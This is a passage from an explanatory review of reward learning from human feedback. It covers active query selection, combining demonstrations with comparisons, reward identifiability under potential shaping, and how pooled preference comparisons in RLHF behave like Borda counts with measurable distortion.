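Each comparison takes little effort, but a robot may need hundreds of them. People can also rate a robot's behaviour instead. Participants in the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reported a low mental workload when doing this, although their ratings varied a lot from person to person.

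### Choosing what to ask

An algorithm that can ask questions should choose the ones expected to give the most information. An earlier method, volume removal, in effect considers only how unsure the robot is about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal rates a choice between two identical clips as highly as any question. The robot can't predict the answer because the person has no basis for choosing, so the expected information is zero.

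Less extreme questions have the same problem. If a robot has narrowed somebody's preferred speed for merging into traffic only to between 20 and 30 miles per hour, it could try to halve that range by asking whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1, but few people could answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Participants found the questions easier on all three tasks when the algorithm maximised information. This algorithm can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from the value of each question, and stop when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

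The algorithm can choose between kinds of feedback in the same way. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later to refine the estimate. But the simulated person never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues warn against always starting with demonstrations. When they simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, an algorithm that assumed a β of 1 for both often asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

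They also tested seven real people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations, and it helped especially when the algorithm chose what to ask for. However, the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, so the study doesn't show how much less reliable demonstrations usually are.

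### Starting with a demonstration and refining with questions

Bıyık and colleagues combined the two sources in a method called DemPref. It uses demonstrations to form an initial probability distribution over reward weights, then updates it after each answer to a comparison question. They proved that if the robot is going to receive a given set of demonstrations anyway, it should use them before choosing its questions, because they help it choose better ones. The warning from Ghosal and colleagues concerns a different decision, whether to request a demonstration at all.

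In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparison questions worked about as well as 30 questions alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a robot-arm task. On the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations. Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future use. Many had struggled to steer the arm. The rewards learned by IRL often weighted obstacle avoidance so heavily that the robot never reached for the goal.

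However, participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. The questions were generated using volume removal, and ones from the information-based method might have been easier to answer.

### Ranking demonstrations and outcomes together

DemPref needs a list of features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which drops this requirement. LEOPARD also avoids summing over every possible behaviour, because it uses only behaviour the algorithm has observed.

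LEOPARD arranges this behaviour in a partial ranking. Good demonstrations rank above the agent's own attempts, which rank above demonstrations of what not to do. If the person has ranked the demonstrations within either group, LEOPARD includes those rankings too. It then treats each item as a noisy-rational choice from a set containing that item and everything ranked below it. It treats each comparison as a separate ranking of two clips. LEOPARD trains the reward model on all these rankings at once, and repeats the process as the agent produces new attempts.

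Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks. With a mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations, it beat both an earlier combined method and the usual sequence of IRL followed by training on comparisons. On Half Cheetah, a running task, it scored an average of 5,650, against 1,540 for the better alternative. Part of the advantage may come from the rankings of demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use.

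They also varied the mixture of feedback. The table gives LEOPARD's average final scores under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
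| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Each mixture of demonstrations and comparisons used proportionally less of each. For Half Cheetah, the options included 512 comparisons, eight good demonstrations, and a mixture of 256 comparisons and four demonstrations. The eight demonstrations therefore counted for about as much as the 512 comparisons, although each demonstration was much longer than a comparison clip.

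Replacing half the comparisons with good demonstrations clearly helped on Cliff Walking and probably helped on Ant. Replacing half the good demonstrations with comparisons didn't clearly help on any task, since the gains on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking were small relative to the variation between runs. The Cliff Walking averages also leave out a few runs with extremely low scores.

### When a mixture beats a single source

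*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Each kind of feedback has its own probability formula, and the method adds up the log-probabilities, so nobody has to choose how much weight to give a demonstration relative to a comparison. Maps of the learned rewards in a grid world show why the sources can complement each other. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path but left much of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the method to overestimate the reward of squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked out the dangerous areas.

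On six simulated tasks, a score of 0 meant acting at random and 100 meant doing as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Using all four kinds of feedback together gave the best score, or tied for it, on four of the six. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 116, compared with 94 for all four kinds together.

The full mixture also had more data, because it received the full allowance of every kind of feedback. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of items, mixtures still matched or beat the best single source on the three tasks with simulated physics, but on the grids, using only one informative kind of feedback often worked better. A mixture is therefore most useful when no single source covers everything that matters, or when extra feedback of another kind is easy to collect.

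Combining kinds of feedback can also compensate for an unreliable source. When the simulated comparisons were noisier than assumed, an algorithm that used only comparisons kept 79% of its score on one grid and 25% on another. An algorithm that used all four kinds of feedback kept 90% on both. But when the demonstrations were noisier than assumed, it kept only 38% and 50%. One likely reason is that a demonstration contains many actions, and the errors from treating each as more deliberate than it was add up. Before adding demonstrations, a researcher needs a realistic estimate of how noisy they are.

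Programs supplied all the feedback in the LEOPARD and MAVRL experiments. LEOPARD's demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and its comparisons came from the Bradley–Terry model that the method assumes. The simulated teachers were therefore skilled, and any mistakes in their comparisons fit the method's assumptions. Real teachers may be less skilled and make systematic mistakes, which could change which mixture of demonstrations and comparisons works best.

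The study of 15 people training a robot arm is better evidence about real teachers, but it shows only that one demonstration and some questions can work better than five demonstrations when the robot is hard to steer. No participant trained a robot with questions alone, so the evidence that a demonstration saves 10 to 25 questions comes entirely from simulated people.

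## How much of the reward can the data determine?

More feedback reduces uncertainty about a reward, but some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. For instance, observing any number of trips along the walker's two original paths could not determine both the penalty for length and the penalty for mud.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. They treat each kind as a function that maps a reward to the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. The data identify the reward up to a class of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when a transformation in that class turns one into the other. For example, preferences over lotteries identify a utility function up to transformations u' = a·u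 + b with a > 0.

### Potential shaping

The most important transformation here is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. A state in which the task ends must have a potential of zero.

Suppose a robot drives from the hall to the kitchen for a reward of r₁, then from the kitchen to its dock for a reward of r₂, which ends the task. After shaping, its return is

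[r₁ + γΦ(kitchen) − Φ(hall)] + γ[r₂ + γΦ(dock) − Φ(kitchen)] = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Φ(dock) − Φ(hall).

The kitchen's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. On a longer path, the potential of every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way (a telescoping sum). Since Φ(dock) is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(hall) from the return.

Suppose the robot can also drive straight from the hall to the dock. The table shows the effect of shaping with γ = 0.9, Φ(hall) = 2 and Φ(kitchen) = 5.

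| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5 |
| Kitchen to dock | 4 | 4 + 0 − 5 = −1 |
| Hall to dock | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |

Before shaping, the route through the kitchen returns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the direct route returns 4. After shaping, they return 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6 and 2. Both returns fall by 2, so the kitchen route is still better by 0.6 and the best policy is unchanged. But the rewards for single steps change order, and driving from the kitchen to the dock goes from the joint highest reward to the lowest.

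Adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping if the task never ends. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state subtracts 1 from each step. If the task can end, the final state's potential must be zero, so this shaping subtracts 10 from the last step instead of 1. That is why subtracting 1 from every step was not harmless for the vacuum robot that could switch itself off early.

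### What each kind of data leaves open

The table summarises the results of Skalse and colleagues, who assume that the researcher knows the environment, the discount factor and, for noisy data, β. "Restricted shaping" means potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. An impossible step is one the environment never produces, and an unreachable step is one the agent can never get to from a starting state.

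| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisy-rational behaviour | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Positive scaling; rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
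| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses of action | At least restricted shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of action | Restricted shaping; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Comparisons between lotteries over courses of action | Restricted shaping; positive scaling; rewards of unreachable steps |

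Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much better they are. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action that never appears must be worse. This assumption rules out the all-zero reward that satisfied Ng and Russell's conditions.

Noisy-rational behaviour reveals more, because the frequencies of two actions in the same state show the difference between their values. Potential shaping lowers both values by Φ(s), which leaves the difference unchanged. The frequencies also depend only on an action's average reward. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 0 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 2.

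Noiseless comparisons of clips give only the order of the clips, and how much this determines about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment in which the robot can repeatedly choose between rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. A person would find one step with the larger reward exactly as good as two steps with the smaller one, and this equality fixes the ratio between them. But if the robot makes one choice among three rewarded options and then stops, there are no sums to compare, so any three positive numbers in the right order fit the answers. For noiseless comparisons of whole courses of action, nobody has worked out the full list of undetectable changes to the reward.

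Noisy comparisons of clips determine the most about the reward. A person could in principle compare a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of zero. If they prefer the step 88% of the time and β is 1, its reward is ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.0. But if all the clips must be equally long, a constant added to every step's reward cancels out, so the comparisons can't determine it.

Noisy comparisons of whole courses of action reveal the differences between their returns. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, so these comparisons fail to detect it only if all starting states have the same potential. Comparisons between lotteries determine returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Adding a constant to the returns corresponds to shaping the reward with the same potential at every starting state, and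 scaling the returns corresponds to scaling the reward by the same positive factor.

### How noise reveals differences

Noiseless comparisons leave much of the reward scale undetermined, whereas noisy ones reveal the size of differences through the rate of disagreement, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the options. The better option then wins 90% of comparisons, so only the order can be learned from the win rates. A researcher who assumed the Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. Under that model, the gap between A and C should be the sum of the other two, so the data would show that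 the model is wrong. Other wrong models can go unnoticed, as a later section explains.

Noisy comparisons determine the unit of the reward scale only because Skalse and colleagues treat the noise parameter β as known. If β is unknown, noisy comparisons of whole courses of action leave exactly the same ambiguity as comparisons of lotteries. Lottery comparisons reveal the relative sizes of differences in return without any assumption about noise, but they require people to rank gambles by expected return, which the Allais paradox shows they don't always do.

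### Using the reward in the same environment

Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decision. In a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues find that every kind of data in the table is enough to compute an optimal policy, except noiseless comparisons, which are discussed in the next section.

Reinforcement learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. Potential shaping preserves this ranking because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Other changes to the reward that leave optimal behaviour the same can alter the ranking, so a reward learned from optimal demonstrations can give the right optimal policy and still rank the others wrongly.

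The table also helps explain when combining sources is useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together determine more than either alone if each reveals something the other doesn't. But noisy comparisons of whole courses of action already determine everything that noisy-rational demonstrations do, so with unlimited data and a correct noise model, demonstrations in the same environment would add nothing. The benefits seen in experiments that combine them must come from limited data or errors in the model.

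### Using the reward in a changed environment

The same ambiguity can cause wrong choices when the environment changes. Suppose somebody installs a second dock in the kitchen doorway, so driving towards the kitchen now ends the task. With the original rewards, driving towards the kitchen is worth 1 and driving to the old dock is worth 4. If the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, the shaped values are still 3.5 and 2, so an agent trained on them would choose the kitchen. The 3.5 includes the potential of the kitchen, which the robot no longer reaches.

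A reward that also depends on the next state could avoid this error, because the shaping term would change along with the outcome. But this outcome is new, so the old data don't determine its reward. The data also don't determine how such a reward divides value between outcomes. Suppose a robot crossing a rug gets through half the time and gets stuck otherwise. Rewards of 4 for getting through and −2 for getting stuck average 1, and so do rewards of −10 and 12, so both pairs predict the same behaviour. If new wheels raise the chance of getting through to 90%, the first pair averages 3.4 and the second averages −7.8.

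Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any action in a state where the transition probabilities change, we can pick any average reward in the new environment and find a reward function that gives the action that average and still fits the demonstrator's old behaviour. The result applies to both optimal and noisy-rational behaviour. Comparisons of whole courses of action are less vulnerable, because a person can compare a run in which the robot gets through with one in which it gets stuck.

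The Lucas critique is a similar concern in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions may not predict the new ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the critique as a reason to look for the rewards people actually face rather than any rewards that reproduce their behaviour.

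### Observing behaviour in several environments

Cao and colleagues study a noisy-rational demonstrator whose reward depends on the state and the action. They prove that for every function v that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and makes v the value of each state:

R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100 are the values v(s), which the researcher can choose freely. If the researcher sets them all to zero, the reward depends only on how often the demonstrator takes each action. An agent trained on it would repeat the demonstrator's habits even if a change in the environment made them useless.

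Behaviour reflects the sum of immediate reward and future value, which makes the two hard to separate. Changing the discount factor can separate them, because it changes the weight of the future but not the immediate reward. Suppose β is 1 and a demonstrator chooses between the two original routes from the hall. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen route is better by 0.6 under both the original and the shaped rewards, so both predict that the demonstrator takes it on 65% of trips. With γ = 0.5, the difference under the original rewards is 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1, so they predict the kitchen route on 27% of trips. Under the shaped rewards it is 3.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 1, so they predict 73%. Observing the demonstrator's choices with γ = 0.5 shows which prediction is right.

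If the demonstrator follows the original rewards, lowering γ by 0.4 lowers the kitchen route's advantage by 1.6, so the missing reward for the step from the kitchen to the dock must be 1.6 / 0.4 = 4.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, can determine the whole reward up to an added constant. The demonstrators must have the same reward in both cases, and the environments must differ enough that no shaping in one would also count as shaping in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if different potentials in the two environments can turn the original reward into the same shaped reward, both rewards fit all the behaviour. With 100 states and four actions, a pair of potentials would have to satisfy 400 equations with only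 200 unknowns, which is usually impossible if the actions have varied effects.

The estimates can be very sensitive to errors. If the discount factors in the robot example were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of only 0.01 in the change in advantage would shift the estimated reward by 1. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would shift it by 0.025. Two very similar environments may therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions but require an impractical amount of data.

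When demonstrators always choose optimally, their behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists rescaling among the reasons that behaviour doesn't identify a reward. According to Cao and colleagues, observing an optimal demonstrator in several well-chosen environments can determine everything about a state-only reward except its scale and an added constant.

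### When one environment is enough

Sometimes the structure of a single environment provides enough variety. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If the demonstrator can move from the same state to either X or Y, the frequencies of the two moves reveal the difference in value between X and Y, because the immediate reward is the same for both moves. Cao and colleagues call two such states linked. They prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. A similar result had been published with AIRL, but Cao and colleagues found its conditions imprecise. Both results hold only if the true reward doesn't depend on the action.

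*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) allows the reward to depend on the action but assumes that the task lasts a fixed number of steps. If the result of each action is also predictable with certainty, noisy-rational behaviour determines the differences in total reward between whole paths. The remaining problem is to work out the reward of each step from these differences.

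Suppose a robot must switch between two rooms at every step. Its starting room and the number of steps then determine how many steps it spends in each room. Without discounting, adding 1 to every reward in one room changes the total equally for all paths with the same start and length, so the robot's behaviour doesn't change. If the robot can also stay where it is, the number of steps in each room can vary between these paths, and the added reward affects its choices.

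Kim and colleagues give a precise test for whether behaviour determines the reward. They draw a graph with a point for each combination of state and action, and assume that every point is reachable from every other. If the task is long enough, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop in the graph. An action that leaves the agent in place creates a loop of length 1, so any such task with this kind of action passes the test. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

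Their result doesn't extend to all environments with random outcomes. In an extreme case, every action leads to a state chosen completely at random. One state might have a much higher reward than the rest, but the agent's behaviour couldn't reveal this, because no action makes that state more likely.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The methods so far rely on a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this model with a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. For an optimal demonstrator, the feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For an imperfect one, the researcher specifies ε, and the set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best possible. With several demonstrators, only the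 rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit remain.

Suppose there are three routes, A, B and C, with non-negative rewards that add up to 1. One demonstrator always takes A and is within 0.2 of the best return. Another always takes B and is within 0.1. Rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are not feasible, because B would be 0.3 worse than A. Rewards of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 are feasible, and so are rewards of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, which make C the best route even though neither demonstrator took it.

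Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's ε is less than the share of time spent on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already covered. For example, if a new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on new combinations and the others have covered 50, the proof applies only if ε is below 0.2 / 50 = 0.004. This requirement is strict, partly because the method spreads a total reward of 1 over all the combinations.

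They also prove two bounds on how much worse the truly optimal policy could look under any reward left in the set. The first is small if a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared levels are low. The second requires declared levels close to the true ones, and demonstrators varied enough that every seriously wrong reward makes at least one of them perform worse than the declared level allows, but none of them has to be nearly optimal. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

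Maximum-entropy IRL and methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, such as T-REX, don't have these guarantees. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the first bound is as small as we like, but the reward found by either alternative still has an error above some fixed amount. One reason is that fitting a reward by likelihood tends to favour whatever the demonstrators do often, even if it is a mistake. These cases prove that such failures are possible, but not that they are typical. Kim and colleagues also report that their method outperformed the alternatives in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models.

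The guarantees depend on declaring the right levels. If the demonstrator who takes B is 0.2 worse than the best route, a declared level of 0.1 excludes the true reward. A level that is too high keeps the true reward but also many wrong ones. A reward that is equal everywhere is always feasible, so the method needs a rule for choosing a useful one. A later section discusses how to make decisions without choosing a single reward.

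The declared levels are also cardinal information, since they limit how much worse a demonstrator's behaviour is than the best. The method therefore needs somebody to supply part of the information about strength of preference, rather than extracting all of it from imperfect behaviour.

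## When is a ranking not enough to choose well?

An agent that can get any outcome for certain needs only a ranking, because it can pick the top outcome. A choice between gambles can also depend on how much better one outcome is than another, as in the coin toss between A and C, so noiseless comparisons don't always determine an optimal policy.

Developers of language models face such gambles. Two versions of a model may each answer different prompts better, and nobody knows which prompts users will send.

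### One judge

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a single judge, the developer, who has preferences over whole models. An algorithm receives a set of available models and any number of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt the judge prefers. They prove that no algorithm can find the judge's favourite model for every set of models and every preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

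Two models and two prompts are enough to prove this. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a medicine dose, model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem, and their other answers are the same. Ann and Ben agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but Ann prefers model 1 because she cares more about the dose, while Ben prefers model 2 because he cares more about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

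More comparisons of this kind can't help, because each one concerns a single prompt. Even choices between gambles on the answers to one prompt wouldn't distinguish Ann from Ben, since the proof allows them to agree on those too. Whitfill and Slocum also show that a judge's preferences over models fix the reward up to a separate constant for each prompt and one positive factor shared by all prompts, whereas data from within prompts would allow a different factor for each. The missing information is therefore how much each prompt counts relative to the others, like the weights in a driving reward.

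The relative value of improvements on different prompts can matter a great deal. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Another model slightly improves the answers to two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

The theorem doesn't matter in practice if one available model gives the best answer to every prompt. To show that training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended up higher than at the start. This suggests there are trade-offs, but some of those examples may have got worse because of ordinary prediction errors rather than because improving the others required it.

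### Inferring strength from frequencies

The theorem assumes that the judge's answers reveal only the order of the options. If Ann and Ben are noisy-rational, how often they pick the better option also depends on how much more they value it. Suppose Ann values the better dose answer 2 more than the worse one and the better poem 1 more than the worse one, while Ben's values are swapped. With β = 1, Ann picks the better dose answer 88% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time, and Ben's percentages are swapped. With enough repeated answers, an algorithm could work out which model each of them prefers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out RLHF, which infers the strength of preferences from such frequencies.

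Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons to doubt that this works. First, as mentioned earlier, real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. Second, how often people pick the better response can be a poor measure of how much better it is, because it also depends on how easily they can see the difference. A response with an obvious typo loses to a corrected version almost every time, and so does a response with dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model then infers similar reward gaps, even though correcting the medical advice matters far more.

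Large gaps in reward would be hard to measure even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. With β = 1, an improvement worth 10 loses about one comparison in 22,000 and an improvement worth 100 essentially never loses, so no realistic dataset could distinguish the two. On the same scale, an improvement worth 0.2 should win only 55% of comparisons, which is much too low if the improvement is fixing an obvious typo.

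A reward model can partly make up for the lack of repeated comparisons by pooling similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs that differ only by a typo, and the corrected version wins in 950 of them. A network that groups these pairs together can estimate a win rate of 95% and a reward gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9, even though no pair was compared twice. But the network also has to distinguish exceptions, such as a typo that changes the dose of a medicine.

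Pooling comparisons can help show how much a quality matters, rather than only how often people prefer it, but some of the comparisons have to set two qualities against each other. For instance, if people prefer accurate advice with a typo to dangerous advice without one, the reward gap for accuracy must be larger than the gap for spelling. A network may then apply the same gaps to prompts where the responses differ in only one of these qualities. This provides some of the missing information about relative importance, but only by assuming that each quality matters as much in one prompt as in another. Ann and Ben could still disagree about how much a poem matters compared with a dose.

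Researchers can also ask people to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this because such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the answers more reliable. Researchers can also learn something about exchange rates this way. If Ann ranks the accurate dose above both poems and the dangerous dose below both, the gap between the doses must be larger than the gap between the poems. But she needs a common standard for judging doses and poems, and her preferences over models don't determine one.

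Generalising across pairs can also introduce errors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that a reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the right order. Suppose a reward model can measure only length. Everyone prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one, and the 100-word answer to a 200-word one. Longer answers win two of the three comparisons, including the one with the largest difference in length, so the fitted model rewards length and wrongly ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one. Real reward models are much more flexible, but they also have to fit many comparisons with shared parameters.

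These arguments don't show how well reward models recover strength of preference in practice. In the one direct test by Whitfill and Slocum, reward gaps learned from comparisons predicted people's stated willingness to pay much less accurately than gaps learned from statements of willingness to pay. A later section discusses this test.

### Many judges

RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people, whose preferences differ in strength as well as direction. Suppose 60% of people favour response X over response Y by 0.1 units of utility, and 40% favour Y by 1. Y has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. X would still win a majority vote, because the vote ignores how strongly people prefer each response.

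Noisy comparisons give a better result here. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the people who favour X pick it 52.5% of the time, and the others pick it 26.9% of the time. X therefore wins 0.6 × 52.5% + 0.4 × 26.9% ≈ 42% of the pooled comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them correctly gives Y the higher reward.

The table also applies when all the differences are larger, because multiplying every difference by 50 has the same effect on people's choices as raising β from 1 to 50.

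| Differences multiplied by | Y's average advantage | X's share of pooled comparisons | Reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 42% | Y |
| 10 | 3.4 | 44% | Y |
| 50 | 17 | 60% | X |

The choice switches from Y to X at a multiplier of about 16. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences, so a preference ten times as strong shifts the win rate nearly ten times as far from 50%. The curve is flat for large differences. People who favour X by 5 pick it 99.3% of the time, and people who favour Y by 50 pick Y practically every time. The pooled win rate then depends almost entirely on how many people favour each option, so more reliable labellers can make the result worse.

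Analysing the pooled win rate differently can't solve the problem, because X would also win 60% of comparisons if everyone favoured X by about 0.4, in which case X would be the right choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this kind of ambiguity arises whenever the curve that turns differences into win rates isn't a straight line. It can disappear if each person answers more than one question and the data record which answers came from the same person. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population.

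The case for Y assumes that both groups measure utility in the same unit. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same β. Someone who answers carelessly looks the same in the pooled data as someone with weak preferences.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on which other responses people compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks each response by its Borda count, which the paper defines as the average probability that a person prefers it to one of the alternatives.

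Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the rewards that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero. This means that the average predicted win rate of each response y equals its observed average:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z ranges over the responses used for comparison. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The proof doesn't assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it does assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

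Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for university applicants. Suppose 80% of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. The other 20% badly need the information. If all the users pick the answer they prefer, the answer that leaves out the grants wins 80% of the time, even though the answer that mentions them has higher average utility.

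The ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. The information about grants violates this condition because its value varies much more between users than an ordinary answer's does.

A Borda count can also go wrong even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other 40% do the reverse. A has the higher average utility and wins 60% of comparisons with B. Then suppose the researchers add a copy of B with a typo, which everyone likes slightly less than B. A wins 60% of comparisons with either one, so its average is still 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against the copy, so its average rises to 70% and it now has the highest reward.

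Near-copies like this are common because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

The example also shows why people might answer dishonestly. If the 60% who like A claim to prefer the copy with the typo to B, B's average falls to 40% and the copy's rises to 50%, so A wins again.

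In many systems, developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A would win in the typo example because it beats both alternatives. But a 51% majority now counts as much as a 99% majority, so the amount of disagreement can no longer be used to infer how strong a preference is.

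Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons judged how helpful a response was and half judged how harmless it was. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher than a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom of that range. The harmful response scored higher for 13% of the jailbreaks, and the model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained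 on these scores would behave.

### Measuring the loss as distortion

Borda counts describe which response a reward model favours, but not how much average utility this choice can sacrifice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by what they call distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the policy that the method produces.

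A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the utility they could have had. Suppose that in the 60/40 case, the 60% who favour X get a utility of 0.1 from X, the 40% who favour Y get a utility of 1 from Y, and all other utilities are 0. The average utility is then 0.06 for X and 0.4 for Y. With β = 50, the reward model picks X, so the distortion is 0.4 / 0.06 ≈ 6.7.

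Gölz and colleagues calculate the distortion in the worst case, with unlimited comparisons. They assume that all utilities are between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

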